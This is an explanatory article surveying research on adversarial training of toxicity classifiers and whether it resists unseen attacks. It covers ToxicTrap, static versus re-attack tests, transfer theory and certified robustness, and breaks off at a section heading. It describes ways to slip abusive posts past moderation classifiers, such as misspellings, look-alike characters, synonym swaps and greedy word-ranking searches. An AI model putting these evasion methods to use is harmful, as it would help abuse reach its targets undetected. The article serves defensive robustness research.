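# Whether adversarially trained toxicity classifiers resist attacks absent from their training data

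## What counts as an unseen attack and how resistance is measured

A toxicity classifier is a machine-learning model that labels text as toxic or benign. News sites, social networks and game companies use these models to remove abusive posts, queue them for a human moderator, or warn people about a comment before they publish it. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary behind the widely used classifier Perspective, calls a comment toxic if it is so rude or unreasonable that it is likely to drive people out of a discussion. Hate speech, which attacks people over a protected characteristic such as religion, is a narrower category, but models that detect it also count as toxicity classifiers.

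People who want an abusive post to stay up can alter its wording until a toxicity classifier labels it benign. A common defence is adversarial training, in which developers collect or generate altered posts, label them correctly and train the classifier on them together with ordinary posts. Later altered posts will differ from those in the training data, slightly or a great deal. When researchers report that a classifier resists "unseen" attacks, what they mean depends on how large that difference was and how they ran the test.

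### Scores, thresholds and opponents

Most toxicity classifiers output a number, which their users must turn into a decision. Perspective scores each post between 0 and 1 for toxicity and, according to Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, also scores attributes such as insult, threat and profanity. A site using Perspective picks a threshold and treats every post above it as toxic. A lower threshold catches more abuse but also flags more harmless posts. Coral, which makes comment software for newsrooms, set its default at 0.8. A GitHub reply to a user of the open-source classifier Detoxify suggests 0.7 as a starting point and says the right value depends on which type of error one can better tolerate.

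Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that Perspective's scores are uncalibrated, although its documentation describes them as probabilities, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that eight in ten readers would find the post toxic. Jigsaw normalised the scores on a data set that was half toxic, unlike any real comment section. In tests of resistance, what counts as an evasion therefore depends partly on the threshold. An altered post that scores 0.75 gets past a site with a threshold of 0.8 but is caught by one with a threshold of 0.7.

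Some classifiers also distinguish between types of toxicity. A multiclass model assigns each post exactly one label, such as benign, offensive or hateful, while a multilabel model predicts separately whether each type of abuse is present. In *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2024) count an attack on a multilabel model as successful only if the model labels the altered post benign and assigns it no toxic label.

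The writer of an abusive post has a reason to mislead a toxicity classifier and usually gets more than one try, whereas few people have a reason to mislead a model that sorts news stories by topic. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a user whose post the classifier has flagged can change the wording a little, keep the meaning and submit the new version.

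The first demonstrated attacks on Perspective date from February 2017, soon after Jigsaw opened a public test page. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) took a sample sentence from that page that contained "idiot" and scored 84%, and lowered the score to 20% by doubling one letter of the insult. They proposed adversarial training as one remedy but doubted that anyone could practically train a model on every variant of every word. Conversation AI, the research effort that produced Perspective, similarly warned that its own models would be "unable to detect patterns of toxicity" they had not seen before.

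Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day. Among the classifiers still available, Hartmann and colleagues list Detoxify, which was trained on data from Jigsaw's public competitions; OpenAI's moderation service, which has thirteen fixed categories; and guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, which are language models that classify a post under a written policy supplied with it. ECNL's *Algorithmic gatekeepers* reports that platforms now also use large language models for automated removal, and York and McSherry's *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026) treats automation as a permanent part of how platforms govern speech. Much of the experimental work on adversarial training, however, concerns BERT and its relatives, smaller language models from 2018 and 2019 that researchers adapt to a task by further training.

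### Kinds of edit and attack recipes

An adversarial example is a toxic post altered so that people still read it as toxic but the classifier labels it benign. Four kinds of edit cover most of what the literature describes. Character changes misspell a word, as in "idiiot". Look-alike or invisible characters leave "idiot" looking the same but change the underlying code, for instance by replacing a Latin letter with one from another alphabet. Word substitution turns "idiot" into "knucklehead". Rewriting the whole sentence can keep the insult without any insulting words, as when "You are an idiot" becomes "I have met doorknobs with more sense than you". Chai and colleagues group attacks more coarsely into character, word and sentence levels, with look-alikes and misspellings in the same group, and add that a single attack can work at several levels.

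People make these edits by hand, and programs make them by following an attack recipe. In *TextAttack*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) rebuilt sixteen published attacks from interchangeable components and found that four parts are enough to describe each one: a goal, a set of permitted edits, a search method, and limits on how far the text may change. ToxicTrap, a family of attacks that Bespalov and colleagues designed for toxicity classifiers, has all four. Its goal is to get a benign label for a post that the classifier had flagged as toxic. Its designers recommend three kinds of edits, which are character changes, look-alike characters and synonyms. Its search ranks the words by their influence on the score and alters them one at a time until the label flips. Its limits allow changes to at most a tenth of the words, require each substitute to be the same part of speech as the original,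 and rule out any version whose meaning has changed too much, as measured by a separate language model.

An attack has to search because there are too many altered versions of a post to try them all. A post of N words with M possible substitutes for each word has (M + 1)^N − 1 altered versions, according to *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021). For a twenty-word post with five substitutes per word, that is about 3.7 quadrillion. An attack samples a tiny fraction of these versions, and so does any training set built from its output.

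### Adversarial training and two methods that resemble it

Yoo and Qi write the objective of adversarial training as follows:

min over θ of E[ L(θ, x, y) + α · L(θ, A(θ, x, y), y) ]

In this formula, x is a post, y is its correct label and θ is the classifier's adjustable parameters. The loss L grows as the classifier gives less weight to the correct label. A is the attack, which takes a post and returns an altered copy, and E is the average over the training data. The first term is the loss on the clean post, and the second is the loss on the attacked copy. The copy keeps the label y, so a toxic post still counts as toxic after the alteration. The factor α scales the second term; Yoo and Qi set it to 1, so both terms count equally. Training adjusts θ to minimize the average.

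The parameters θ also appear inside A because the attack searches for an alteration that works against the current classifier. Once the classifier changes, old adversarial examples may stop working and others may start to. Yoo and Qi therefore reran the attack before every pass through the training data after the first, each time until they had adversarial examples equal in number to a fifth of the training set. Many studies use a method that takes less computation. They attack a finished model once, store the resulting adversarial examples, and train a new model on those plus the original data. Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, call this adversarial data augmentation, while Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2024), in *TaeBench*, call much the same procedure adversarial training. The stored examples reflect the old model's weaknesses, which the new model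 may not share.

In perturbation augmentation, developers add altered copies of training posts, for instance with letters swapped at random, without searching for alterations that change the classifier's label. Morris and colleagues provide it as a separate function in their software because it needs only two parts of an attack recipe, the permitted edits and the limits on them. The method takes little computation, but the classifier may already label many of the copies correctly, and training on those improves it little.

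Another method alters word vectors, the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent words or pieces of words. Developers shift these numbers slightly in whichever direction raises the loss, then train the model on the result. This requires no search through possible texts, but the shifted vector generally does not match any real word, so it is unclear whether resistance to such shifts carries over to real edits. Si and colleagues gave training on altered text a separate name to avoid confusion with this method, which earlier work had found ineffective against attacks on text.

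### Measures of resistance

Researchers usually measure a classifier's resistance by the attack success rate, which is the share of toxic posts it originally caught that get past it after being altered. Suppose a classifier catches 90 of 100 toxic posts. If an attacker alters those 90 and 60 of them now pass, the attack success rate is 60 out of 90, or 67%. The ten posts the classifier missed from the start are excluded because they already passed without alteration.

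Other measures give different numbers for the same results. After the attack, the classifier catches 30 of the original 100 toxic posts, so its accuracy on them has fallen from 90% to 30%. Chai and colleagues describe "after-attack" measures of this type, which count the posts missed at the outset along with the altered ones. Because the same experiment can yield an attack success rate of 67% and an after-attack accuracy of 30%, comparing the first figure from one study with the second from another would be misleading.

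Zhu and colleagues define "attack success rate" differently, as the share of a stored collection of adversarial examples that a classifier labels benign. If a second classifier were given the 60 posts that got past the first classifier in the example and missed 15, the rate would be 25%. It might have missed some of those 15 in their original wording too, so the rate mixes ordinary errors with errors that the alteration caused.

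Whichever denominator a study uses, the success rate depends on the classifier, the attack recipe and the recipe's limits. Yoo and Qi explain that their success rates look low because they allowed only small changes to the text. Loosening the limit on changes in meaning raises the rate, partly because some of the altered posts are no longer abusive. Zhu and colleagues describe an automatic attack that changed "incompetent idiots" to "capable geeks". The classifier correctly labelled the new sentence benign, but the attack was counted as a success. Human reviewers judged about 89% of a sample of the machine-generated posts to be toxic. The rest inflate the success rate, and using them for training adds harmless text labelled "toxic" to the training data.

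A classifier that labels everything toxic has an attack success rate of zero, so studies need to report at least two other numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered posts that the classifier labels correctly. The false positive rate is the share of benign posts that it labels toxic. A classifier that flags 20 of 1,000 benign posts has a false positive rate of 2%. Hosseini and colleagues also found false positives when they demonstrated their evasions. The sentence that had scored 84% with "idiot" still scored 73% when they changed it to "not an idiot", which is enough for removal at a threshold of 70%.

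Clean accuracy alone can be misleading because toxic posts are rare in many data sets. The Wikipedia comments that Jigsaw released for its competition are a standard data set in this field, and the test portion that Bespalov and colleagues used contains 8,909 toxic posts among roughly 185,000. A model that labeled all of them benign would be about 95% accurate. Many papers therefore also report F1, which combines the share of toxic posts caught with the share of flagged posts that are toxic, or AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic post scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one.

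### Five meanings of "unseen"

The least demanding meaning of "unseen attack" is a new post altered by a known recipe. Zhu and colleagues ran 25 recipes on two data sets, trained classifiers on one portion of the output and tested them on another, and described the result as robustness against unseen attacks. The test posts were new, but the same recipes had produced the training examples. Such a test can show that the classifier did not merely memorise particular posts. It also covers a real threat, since Hosseini and colleagues noticed that an alteration which lowers the score of one phrase is likely to lower the score of others, so evaders can reuse what worked. But the result is the least one would hope for, and Yoo and Qi call it "hardly surprising" that training on an attack makes a model more resistant to that same attack.

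A new recipe that uses known edits is somewhat farther from the training data. Researchers can test resistance to it with a held-out attack, which they exclude from training and use only for testing. Bespalov and colleagues trained a classifier on the output of five recipes adapted from the general literature and then attacked it with ToxicTrap. The classifier had already seen misspellings and synonyms, though not this recipe, and the researchers suggest that the attacks may share underlying patterns. How much is new in such a test depends on the recipe's components, which are hard to judge from its name. Of the sixteen attacks that Morris and colleagues catalogue, six draw their substitute words from the same type of synonym-oriented word vectors, and some of these differ mainly in search method or limits.

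A new kind of edit should share no components with the edits used in training, as when a classifier trained on misspellings is tested on synonyms, or one trained on synonyms is tested on fully rewritten sentences. Chai and colleagues warn that new attacks of this sort can emerge at any level of the text. The boundaries between kinds are a matter of judgement. After training on misspellings, a researcher who treats look-alike characters as a separate kind will call a test on them new, while one who groups both as character-level edits will not. Recipes that combine several kinds of edit make the classification harder still, since a classifier trained on their output may already have seen nearly everything in the test.

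An attack can also be unseen because it comes from a new type of author, a person rather than a program or the reverse. A program makes only permitted edits within set limits, while a person can mix any kinds of edit and rely on allusions that other people will understand. Training on posts from one type of author and testing on posts from the other changes the edits, the number of edits per post, and often the subject of the posts, all at once.

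Text from a new platform, or abuse aimed at a new target, is farthest from the training data. Wikipedia editors on discussion pages write differently from people on Twitter, and the words used to abuse one group may not be used against another. A classifier can therefore fail even when nobody is trying to evade it. For this reason, Yoo and Qi measure accuracy on data from elsewhere, which they call cross-domain generalisation, separately from resistance to attack. Moderators face both problems at once, because evaders also move between platforms and pick new targets.

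This order ranks attacks by their distance from the training data, which may not match their difficulty exactly. A held-out recipe with loose limits and unlimited attempts may be harder to resist than a few clumsy misspellings of a kind absent from the training data.

### Static tests and re-attacks

Each of these meanings can be tested in two ways. In a static test, researchers create a fixed set of adversarial examples, usually by attacking another model, and test every classifier on that set. In a re-attack, they run the attack again on the retrained classifier, so the search can find that classifier's own weaknesses. Bespalov and colleagues re-attacked with a held-out recipe, while Zhu and colleagues ran a static test with known recipes, but both papers use the word "unseen".

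The static test is appropriate when an attacker prepares posts elsewhere and gets one try. It also takes much less time, because a stored collection can be reused on any number of classifiers. Zhu and colleagues needed about 30 hours to run twenty recipes against a single binary classifier, even though they attacked only toxic posts. The test's weakness is that the search for each example stopped at the first version that got past one particular model. That model necessarily fails on every stored success, so almost any other model will look better.

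Si and colleagues showed that accuracy in a static test, which reuses stored adversarial examples, can rise by about forty percentage points without any gain in resistance. They trained a BERT model to tell positive from negative film reviews and attacked it, which cut its accuracy to 5.7%. Then they trained two more copies on the same data, without any defence, changing only the random seed that fixes the starting values and the order of training. The copies scored 45.4% and 45.8% on the examples stored from the first attack, but 3.5% and 3.0% when the attack was run afresh against each copy. A study that reports a static test therefore needs an undefended copy with a new seed for comparison. Some earlier papers did not state which type of test they had used, and Si and colleagues had to email the authors to find out.

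## What theory says about attacks outside the training set

In theory, adversarial training is a contest between an attacker, who picks the most damaging alteration of each post, and a developer, who picks the parameters that keep the damage small. Mathematicians call this a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over a in A′ of L(θ, a(x), y) ]

As before, θ stands for the parameters, x for the post, y for its label and L for the loss. A′ is the set of alterations the developer allows in training, such as all one-letter misspellings, and a(x) is the post after alteration a.

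The formula depends only on texts that the alterations in A′ can produce from the posts in the data. If a classifier solved the problem perfectly and someone reversed its labels on all other texts, the formula's value would stay the same, so the formula gives no basis for preferring the original classifier to the altered one. Real models behave more sensibly than that on unfamiliar text, but the formula does not guarantee it.

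Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, distinguish the source, the set of alterations available in training, from the target, the set an attacker can use. If the source contains the whole target, the worst-case loss on the target cannot exceed the worst-case loss on the source. If the target contains the whole source plus other alterations, its worst-case loss is at least as high as the source's and could be far higher. The second case usually applies to people evading a classifier, because someone who learns to rewrite sentences can still misspell words.

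Even inside A′, the promise is weaker than it looks, because developers use whatever their attack's search finds instead of the true maximum. Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, point out that accuracy against such a search is only an upper limit on accuracy against every permitted change. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) compared adversarial training with an exhaustive check of all permitted changes and found weaknesses that remained after training.

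### Average and worst-case performance

Chai and colleagues define two goals for a classifier D. P(D, a) is its performance under attack a, and A is the set of all attacks on text, including those nobody has invented yet:

generalizability = minimum over a in A of P(D, a)

accuracy = average over a in A of P(D, a)

This "accuracy" is an average over attacks and has nothing to do with clean accuracy. Chai and colleagues argue that earlier defences raised the average over a subset A′ and mostly ignored the minimum. The two can move in opposite directions, as in this invented example, which gives the percentage of toxic posts still caught under each kind of edit:

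| Classifier | Misspellings | Look-alikes | Synonyms | Rewritten sentences | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 45 | 50 | 45 | 45 | 40 |
| After training | 90 | 80 | 50 | 20 | 60 | 20 |

The average detection rate rises by 15 points, but the worst-case rate falls by 20. Before, an evader's best option was misspelling words, which got 60% of posts through. An evader who discovers the new weak spot will rewrite sentences instead and get 80% through.

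Nobody can compute a classifier's worst-case or average accuracy over all attacks, so researchers test a finite list. Adding an attack to the list can never raise the measured worst-case accuracy, so every published worst-case figure is optimistic. The average can rise or fall, depending on whether the added attacks are easier or harder to resist than those already on the list.

An attacker may also choose a different attack for each post. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues measured the effect of this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025). They trained a model against one type of pixel noise and tested it on four attacks. Its accuracy averaged 36.28% across the four and was lowest, at 2.08%, against slight warping of the image. When the attacker could pick the most effective of the four for each photograph,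 accuracy fell to 1.24%. This last test most resembles moderation when users keep trying until a post gets through.

### Arguments for and against transfer

Resistance may carry over to new attacks because different attacks often exploit the same weakness. Suppose a classifier flags "You are an idiot and nobody wants you here" only because of the word "idiot". A misspelling, a look-alike letter and a synonym all defeat it by removing the one word it relies on. If training on misspellings forces the classifier to use the rest of the sentence, it should improve against all three.

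In their 2025 paper, Dai and colleagues prove a result that makes this idea more precise. Let L₁ and L₂ be a model's average losses under two attacks, with L₁ the larger, and let d₁ and d₂ be the furthest that each attack can move the model's output on a given example. With high probability,

L₁ − L₂ ≤ M × average of (d₁ + d₂) + D

where M limits how fast the loss changes with the output, and D is a sampling error that shrinks as the number of examples grows. A model whose output hardly moves under either attack must therefore resist both about equally well. The developer, however, can only control the movement under the known attack. Dai and colleagues added a penalty on that movement to the training against pixel noise. Accuracy against warping, which the model had never met, rose from 2.08% to 48.23%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.17% to 89.43%. So transfer is possible, at least for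 images, but ordinary adversarial training had produced almost none of it.

Some theory covers attacks that differ from those in training only in size. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) studies attacks that append a string to a language model's input. It proves, for a simplified model, that the string length needed in training grows only with the square root of the length used in the attack. Both strings come from the same kind of attack, so the theorem does not extend to a new kind.

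Adversarial training may not transfer to new attacks because a model can learn the signs of particular edits. Attack recipes for toxicity classifiers usually alter only toxic posts, since harmless ones need no disguise. When they do, every altered post in the training data is labelled "toxic", and the model can lower its loss by treating signs of alteration as signs of abuse. Signs of alteration are easy to learn. In *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025), a detector trained to recognise images altered by one attack detected similar attacks with 99.80% accuracy. Its F1 score was 99.25% on the similar attacks and 84.39% on a dissimilar one.

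Altered words may sometimes share no feature that a classifier could learn. In *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020) note that when a model splits words into pieces, swapping two letters changes the pieces of one word quite differently from those of another. They add that the defender needs to know which words the attacker will alter, and attackers can easily choose different ones.

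### A worked example with misspellings

A hypothetical classifier has a fixed vocabulary and gives each word in it a weight. A post's score is the highest weight among its words, and the classifier flags scores above 0.5. "Idiot" and "moron" have weight 1. All other words in the vocabulary have weight 0, including "knucklehead", which was too rare in the training data to acquire a higher one. The classifier converts any string outside the vocabulary to the same unknown token, which also has weight 0.

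The developer now trains the classifier on toxic posts that misspell "idiot". The classifier reads every misspelling as the same unknown token, so training can lower the loss only by raising that token's weight, say to 1.

| Post | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| You are an idiot | 1 | 1 |
| You are an idiiot | 0 | 1 |
| You are a morron | 0 | 1 |
| You are a knucklehead | 0 | 0 |
| See you tomorow | 0 | 1 |

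The classifier now catches "morron", even though the developer never altered the word "moron". A test with a new way of misspelling words would show excellent resistance to an unseen attack. But the classifier is no better at catching synonyms, and it flags harmless typos. It would also flag unfamiliar surnames and foreign words. An attack success rate would not count these false positives.

Adding misspelled benign posts to the training data would not solve the problem. The classifier receives "idiiot" and "tomorow" as the same token, so if two posts differ only in that word, it must flag both or neither. A model that reads letters or pieces of words can distinguish the two, but it may still learn to treat misspellings as a sign of toxicity if doing so improves its accuracy on the training data.

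The example also shows where a proof of transfer can fail. Dai and colleagues (2022) show that resistance to source attacks limits the damage from target attacks if an "expansion function" exists. This function converts the largest change that source attacks can cause into an upper limit on the change that target attacks can cause, and it must convert zero into zero. On posts with a known insult, misspellings now change the toy classifier's score by 0 while synonyms change it by 1, so no such function exists. Dai and colleagues prove that one exists for certain linear models and pixel noise, but say that it is unclear whether one exists for neural networks and that their bounds can be quite loose.

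*All You Need is "Love"* (Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues, 2018) describes a real model with the opposite tendency. A neural network trained on a small set of tweets labelled 89% of merely offensive posts non-hateful, so it appeared to be good at telling them from hateful ones. But on average, more than 40% of the words in each of the offensive posts were outside its vocabulary, and it had learned to associate the unknown token with harmless text. An attacker could therefore evade it by misspelling words. The paper also found that character-based models were consistently harder to attack than word-based ones.

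### Training against several kinds of edit at once

Training a classifier on more kinds of edit will not always make it resist all of them. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves that in some settings no classifier can resist two kinds of alteration at once, however much data it has.

Tramèr and Boneh consider a setting with two labels, +1 and −1. One strong feature usually equals the label, and many weak features each lean slightly towards it, with random noise added. If there are 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.02 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 1, their sum averages 200 with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label about 98% of the time. One attacker may change features by a total of 2, which is enough to reverse the strong feature but moves the sum by only 1%. Another may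 shift every feature by 0.04, which doesn't change the strong feature's sign but moves the sum by 400, to an average of −200. A classifier that relies on the strong feature resists the second attacker but fails against the first, and one that relies on the sum does the reverse. Tramèr and Boneh prove that for every classifier in this setting, the error rates under the two attacks average at least one half, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

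In a toxic post, an insult resembles the strong feature, and hints spread over the sentence resemble the weak ones. Misspelling the insult removes the strong feature, and changing the tone weakens the hints. This is only an analogy, and Tramèr and Boneh caution that their setting is much simpler than real data.

Their experiments with images showed a milder conflict. On CIFAR-10, separate models reached 71.0% and 66.2% accuracy against two types of noise. Without any conflict, a single model could have reached 66.2% against an attacker free to choose either type, but the best one reached 61.1%. On handwritten digits, a model trained on three types of noise scored only 52% against attacks that didn't rely on gradients, the slopes of the loss that usually guide the search. The model had seemed to resist all three types because training had partly disabled gradient-based search without removing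 the weakness.

Attackers can also combine alterations. A handwritten-digit classifier trained on both noise and small rotations scored 83.8% when the attacker had to choose one, but 62.6% when the attacker could combine weaker versions of both. Misspelling one word and replacing another is a similar combination, so a toxicity classifier trained on each kind of change separately may still fail when they appear together.

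Training against one kind of attack after another can also weaken a model's defense against the earlier kinds. When Dai and colleagues updated their noise-trained model using only warped images, its accuracy against the original noise dropped from 69.7% to 45.45%. When they used their penalty in both training stages, it dropped less, from 69.84% to 62.22%.

### Guarantees for altered text

A classifier has certified robustness on a particular text when there is a proof that no alteration in a specified set can change the text's label. This proof replaces the search for a successful attack within that set.

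*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) fixes a list of permitted substitutes for every word, based on up to eight neighbours in a space of word vectors. The method finds the lowest and highest value that each number in a word's vector can take across those substitutes, then uses these limits to calculate limits for each layer of the model, including the final score. In a simple classifier like the one in the misspelling example, if the substitutes for "idiot" are "fool", with weight 0.8, and "dunce", with weight 0.6, the score of "You are an idiot" cannot fall below 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the post is therefore certified. If "knucklehead" is missing from the list, the certificate does not cover it.

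Jia and colleagues trained models to keep the worst-case limit on the side of the correct label. On film reviews, which had a median of 10³¹ permitted versions each, these models were 75% accurate under attack, compared with 35% for models trained with perturbation augmentation and 8% for models trained normally. The guarantee holds only if the attacker uses substitutes from the lists and every substitute preserves the correct label. Jones and colleagues add that such limits become too loose to be useful for models as large as BERT.

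Robust encodings are a defense that works with any model. The method groups words into clusters, replaces each word and its typos with a code for the cluster, and gives the classifier only the codes. The attacker may make one edit inside every word, provided the first and last letters stay in place. Under this rule, "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 permitted versions, but the versions of a sentence usually produce few enough different codes that a computer can check them all. Across six language tasks, none of them toxicity detection, BERT with these codes had 71.3% accuracy against every permitted version, while BERT with a typo corrector had 35.3% against an attack that tried only some of them.

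The method lowered clean accuracy from 86.2% to 76.1%. Large clusters keep the codes stable under typos but erase differences between words. The unknown token in the misspelling example is an extreme case. The guarantee no longer holds if the attacker changes a first letter or makes two edits in a word. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to synonyms, but think inserted sentences and rearranged syntax are harder to cover.

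Another approach, randomized smoothing, classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and takes a majority vote. *CluCERT* (2025) masks some words and replaces them with similar ones, and *SAFER* (2020) certifies BERT against lists of synonyms. *CERT-ED* (2024) deletes tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads. If each copy loses 90% of its tokens at random and an attacker has replaced r tokens, the chance that a copy has lost all the replacements, and so is the same as one made from the original, is 0.9^r. Five replacements can shift the vote by at most 41 percentage points, so if 95% of a post's copies were classified as toxic, the post is guaranteed to keep its label against five replacements but not six.

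This certificate limits the number of edits but not their kind. Misspellings, invisible characters and synonyms all count as changed tokens, so the certificate can cover kinds of edit that the developer has never seen. It does not cover a rewritten sentence, which changes too many tokens. *AdaptDel* (2025), which varies the deletion rate, resisted five common attacks about as well as CERT-ED, while a model trained on shifted word vectors remained vulnerable to some word substitutions.

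The guarantees remain narrow. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, 2025) count single-character insertions, deletions and replacements over a whole text. On news stories, they could verify 38.80% accuracy against one such edit and 13.93% against two. *S-GBT* (2026) still allows a word to be replaced only by its nearest neighbours in a vector space, much as Jia and colleagues did seven years earlier.

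Chai and colleagues try to cover every attack that preserves meaning, including rewritten sentences. A language model rewords the submitted post N times, and the classifier averages its scores over all N + 1 versions. They prove that the label is correct with probability at least

1 − σ² / ((N + 1)δ²)

where σ² is the variance of the scores and δ is the distance between their expected value and the threshold. With σ = 0.3 and δ = 0.2, nine rewordings guarantee 77.5% and ninety-nine guarantee about 98%.

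The proof assumes that the expected score is on the correct side of the threshold and that the submitted post has the same expected score as its rewordings. It also implicitly assumes that their errors are uncorrelated. The second assumption is doubtful because an evader chooses a post for its low score. The third fails if the classifier misses a veiled insult in every rewording. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of their average never falls below σ²/2, and with the same σ and δ the bound gives no guarantee for any number of rewordings.

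## Experiments that hold out one automatic attack

Bespalov and colleagues published the first direct test in July 2023. They trained a toxicity classifier on the output of five automatic attacks, excluding their own attack, ToxicTrap, and then ran ToxicTrap against the retrained classifier. Its success rate was 6% to 8%, down from 72% before retraining. The test is informative because the attack was absent from training and searched the retrained model afresh for weaknesses. Most later experiments lacked one of these two features, though they used far more adversarial examples and newer classifiers.

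### ToxicTrap against undefended classifiers

Bespalov and colleagues attacked three classifiers. Two were a binary and a multilabel model, both built on DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, and trained on 1.48 million of Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments. The third was a BERT model trained on 20,000 tweets to label each one benign, offensive or hateful. About 5% of the training comments are toxic, but 83% of the training tweets are, because the people who compiled them searched for words on a hate speech list.

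Against undefended classifiers, ToxicTrap got about 99% of toxic comments past each of the two Jigsaw classifiers and 72% of toxic tweets past the tweet classifier. On unaltered text, the Jigsaw classifiers caught only 60% and 65% of toxic comments, while the tweet classifier caught 97% of toxic tweets. Using synonyms alone, ToxicTrap succeeded on 96% to 97% of the comments and 67% of the tweets, so misspellings and look-alike characters added only a few percentage points.

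ToxicTrap's search is greedy, so it never undoes an alteration. The recommended version measures a word's influence on the score by replacing the word with an unknown token, and a variant deletes the word instead. Bespalov and colleagues also tried beam search, which keeps several partly altered versions of a post and continues from the best of them. Beam search raised the attack's success rate against the tweet classifier from 72% to 90%, but it needed an average of 442 queries per tweet instead of 48. They therefore recommended the greedy search and used it in all the tests after adversarial training.

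### Training on ToxicTrap and on five other attacks

To train against five attacks, Bespalov and colleagues first trained the tweet classifier on ordinary tweets. They then ran five attack recipes from the general literature against it, adapted to produce a benign label, and collected adversarial examples from each recipe up to a fixed share of the training set. They continued training on the ordinary tweets and all the adversarial examples. For comparison, they trained other classifiers on ToxicTrap's output. They re-attacked every retrained classifier with ToxicTrap.

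| Classifier | Adversarial examples in training | ToxicTrap success | F1 on ordinary posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | None | 72.2% | 0.730 |
| Tweets | ToxicTrap | 11.2% | 0.738 |
| Tweets | Five other attacks | 6.1% | 0.685 |
| Comments, binary | None | 99.3% | 0.823 |
| Comments, binary | ToxicTrap | 60.3% | 0.823 |
| Comments, multilabel | None | 98.8% | 0.587 |
| Comments, multilabel | ToxicTrap | 71.7% | 0.594 |

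The 6.1% is for the version of ToxicTrap that ranks words with the unknown token. The version that deletes words succeeded on 8.3% of tweets. Two tables in the paper list different versions for the 11.2%.

Training on five other attacks protected the tweet classifier against ToxicTrap better than training on ToxicTrap itself. The variety of attacks may explain this, but so may the number of adversarial examples, because each attack had its own quota and five attacks could supply up to five times as many examples as one. Training a classifier on five times as many ToxicTrap examples would have separated the two explanations, but Bespalov and colleagues did not do this.

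Training on five attacks also made the classifier worse on ordinary tweets. F1 fell from 0.730 to 0.685, and recall, the share of each class labeled correctly, fell from 0.710 to 0.641. Both figures are averages that weight the three classes equally, although only 145 of about 2,500 test tweets are hateful. The published averages don't show which classes lost recall. If the whole loss fell on hateful tweets, the classifier would mislabel about 30 more of them. If it labeled those offensive instead, a site that removes both classes would still remove them. If the whole loss fell on benign tweets, the classifier would wrongly flag about 95 more of roughly 460.

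The retrained classifier may simply have become more likely to label tweets offensive, which would also make it harder to evade. The area under the curve barely moved, from 0.935 to 0.932, so the classifier's scores still ranked tweets about as well as before. This suggests that training mainly shifted the point at which it chooses one label over another. Bespalov and colleagues attacked only toxic posts, so they did not measure how often the retrained classifier flags benign tweets with misspellings or unusual synonyms.

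### How new the held-out attack was

ToxicTrap was absent from the five-attack training, but its edits were not.

| Recipe | Misspellings | Look-alike characters | Synonyms | How it ranks words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | No | No | Yes | Slope of the loss |
| TextFooler | No | No | Yes | Deletion |
| PWWS | No | No | Yes | Unknown token, weighted by the best substitute |
| DeepWordBug | Yes | No | No | Deletion |
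| TextBugger | Yes | Yes | Yes | Deletion |
| ToxicTrap (held out) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unknown token or deletion |

TextBugger already combines all three kinds of edit. TextBugger and A2T take synonyms from the same word vectors as ToxicTrap. A2T and ToxicTrap consider twenty candidates for each word, while TextBugger considers five. ToxicTrap's ways of ranking words also appear in some form among the training recipes. The held-out attack was therefore a new combination of known parts, and the experiment doesn't show how the classifier handles kinds of edit absent from its training.

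The result is still useful, because people evading a classifier also recombine familiar tricks, and a classifier that had only memorised the patterns of five attack programs would have failed. The remaining successes in the re-attack also took more effort. ToxicTrap needed 78 queries per tweet instead of 48 and altered 33% of the words instead of 19%. Both percentages exceed the recipe's stated limit of 10% of the words, so the limit cannot have applied strictly to these short posts.

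An attacker that searches more thoroughly might succeed more often. Beam search raised success against the undefended classifier by 18 points, but Bespalov and colleagues did not test it against the adversarially trained one. Their appendix describes a broader experiment that leaves out each recipe in turn and trains on the others, but it reports no results. The 6% to 8% figure comes from one held-out attack, with two ways of ranking words, on one data set.

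The Jigsaw comments give reason to doubt that the result on tweets would hold elsewhere. After training on ToxicTrap, the attack still succeeded on 60% of comments against the binary classifier and 72% against the multilabel one, though it needed about twice as many queries and altered nearly twice as many words as before. Bespalov and colleagues did not report training on five attacks for comments, but the results would resemble those on tweets only if an attack absent from training were easier to resist than the one used in training.

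Two differences between the data sets may explain the gap. Comments are usually longer than tweets, so an attacker has more words to alter. Toxic examples also make up only 5% of the Jigsaw training data, compared with 83% of the tweet data. A Jigsaw classifier is therefore likely to label a comment benign unless it detects evidence of abuse, and an attacker only has to hide that evidence. The tweet classifier is likely to label unclear cases offensive, so an attacker has to make the tweet look harmless. Most real comment sections are closer to the Jigsaw data, with mostly benign comments.

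### A filtered collection of 264,672 attacks

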